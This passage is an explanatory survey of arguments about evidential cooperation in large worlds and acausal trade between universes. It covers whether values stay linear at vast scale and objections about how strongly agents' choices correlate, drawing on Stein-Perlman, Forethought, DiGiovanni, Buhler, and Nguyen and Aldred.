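Cooper also expects some values to matter a lot while using few resources, including values that favour diversity within a universe and values that concern particular situations. In a universe with 1,000 units of resources, for example, P might gain 1 from every unit spent on it, while another value gains 20 from each of the first 5 units spent on variety and nothing after that. Equal weights assign 5 units to variety and 995 to P. The division is the same for any relative weight of the second value above 0.05, so an error in the weights is very unlikely to change it. The universe is still 99.5 percent "diamonds", and the second value reaches its maximum.

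Stein-Perlman describes two stranger cases. Some people may want a small structure to exist in many universes, and others may want an entire small universe to serve one purpose. He suggests that if a tenth of universes were dramatically better than the rest at producing goods, most of the other nine-tenths might go to wishes like these. For example, if ten universes could each produce 1,000 and ninety could each produce 1, using all ninety for these wishes would reduce total output by less than 1 percent.

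### Whether values are linear at this scale

The argument so far depends on values staying linear even when the resources are galaxies. Forethought thinks such values are reasonably likely after artificial superintelligence is developed, for two main reasons.

One argument for specialization is that people will be extremely rich. If part of what someone wants has diminishing returns and part is linear, a rich person soon runs out of attractive options in the first part and spends the rest on the linear part. In the model above, a person with $10,000 spends $400 on basics, and so does a person with $100 trillion. This argument assumes that a linear part exists. Forethought observes that people today tend to spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods however much good a dollar does, and that such people would not spend more on consensium if coordination made it cheaper. They never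 saturate any part of their preferences, so growing richer does not change the fractions they spend.

Forethought's other reason is that trade should shift resources toward people with linear values. People with diminishing returns prefer safe holdings, so they should be willing to sell risky claims on distant regions to people with linear values. For example, someone with logarithmic utility would accept 1 unit for certain in place of a claim with equal chances of paying 10 units or 0.1, though the claim pays 5.05 on average. A buyer with linear values who makes many such purchases can expect to own about five times as much as the sellers. If the weights in a compromise depend on who controls what, as Oesterheld thought they probably should, linear values would get most of the weight even if few people held them.

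Forethought also examined other forms of preference. In the cases it checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading power sometimes did. For example, if everyone first needs one unit for private purposes and then cares only about shared goods, a million people use a million units privately, while a single ruler would use only one. Forethought is "massively uncertain" about which forms will prevail.

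### Whether anyone elsewhere would reciprocate

Several commenters on Stein-Perlman's post rejected the argument at an earlier step. One could not see how he would benefit from goods made in another universe, since nobody can send them here. Stein-Perlman agreed that the case depends on people caring about what happens elsewhere, and said he cares a good deal. Another asked how anyone can know that these universes exist or what they are like. Stein-Perlman chose not to argue the point, named four well-known writers on AI who he believes take acausal cooperation seriously, and said the post could be read as beginning with "if acausal cooperation works out". Other commenters objected that this was an appeal to authority. Another argued that whatever other universes produce is already fixed, so giving up one's own production gains nothing. Stein-Perlman replied that good predictors respond to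 one's decision procedure, as in Newcomb's problem. This is the old dispute about declining Lewis's $1,000, which the size of the gains can't settle.

DiGiovanni's main objection is narrower, and it applies even to people who accept that part. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this holds for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences. If he is right, someone who helps another value gets little evidence that its supporters will help hers, but a lot of evidence that people who share her values are giving their resources away.

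In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, a million agents can each either take $1 for their own value or distribute $3 equally among all the agents' values. Ten thousand of them share your values. Your choice raises the chance that each of these makes the same choice by 0.2 percentage points, and the chance for each of the others by 0.1 points. Taking the dollar then yields about $21 in expectation for your value, and distributing yields about $30. If your influence on the others were 0.05 points instead, distributing would yield only about $15. The two options break even when that influence is near 0.07 points, about a third of your influence on the agents who share your values, because distributing triples the money.

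Finnveden's test for paperclip and staple makers gives the same kind of limit. If agents who share your values respond to your choice a hundred times as strongly as others do, even a fiftyfold gain is too small. Specialization between universes with different physics might still pass the test, since Stein-Perlman thinks the gains could be astronomical. But the agents whose physics differs most from ours are probably also among those who reason least like us. Near-copies of us would respond most strongly, but they share our values and have nearly the same yields, so we have nothing to exchange with them.

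Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives a reason to expect the pattern that DiGiovanni describes. For two agents' choices to be linked, they need compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence. He thinks this combination is very fragile, since a person's conclusions may depend on her mood or on who is talking to her. Where it occurs, he thinks the most likely cause is a common origin, which also tends to produce common values. He compares this to animals that look and behave alike, usually because they are related and only rarely because they evolved the same traits independently. Buhler wrote the piece in 2023, no longer endorses all of it and considers DiGiovanni's version better.

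The argument from fragility is weaker than the argument from common origin. If every link between agents is weak, influence on allies shrinks along with influence on everyone else, and only the ratio between the two matters. Nguyen and Aldred therefore do not worry about small influence as such. Slight influence on each of an enormous number of agents still adds up to a large effect. But a larger number of agents doesn't improve a bad ratio, because it multiplies the losses as well as the gains.

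Their main answer to the worry about correlation is that agents in very different positions may face the same abstract choice: whether to commit themselves to serving the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. Finnveden similarly counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action that people in different situations can share. If so, agents with opposite values could make correlated choices, because the commitment doesn't refer to any particular value. One commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's piece doubted that people can make such a commitment. People may intend today to help other values, but when helping would require a sacrifice they will decide again, in a concrete situation that few others share. Their decision then is evidence mainly about people in that same situation.

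The objection also applies to shared goods. In Forethought's version of ECL, the value to you of funding consensium is multiplied by the number of correlated agents who share your consensus values, divided by the number who share your private ones. Suppose your choice moves a million agents who all value consensium. If only a thousand of them share your private values, the factor is 1,000. If 900,000 do, the factor is about 1.1, and you should fund consensium only if you value it at least 90 percent as much as your private good. Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely decision procedures and private values are correlated, and so about the size of this factor.

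Simulation might avoid the problem, since an agent that can predict another's choices does not need to resemble it. Stein-Perlman relies on simulation and thinks people would need it even for ECL, to find out what others want. Buhler expects that simulations accurate enough to identify one's correlated partners would use more resources than the trade could return, though he was writing about humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk does not currently count ECL among its research priorities, according to its *Overview* of work on the subject.
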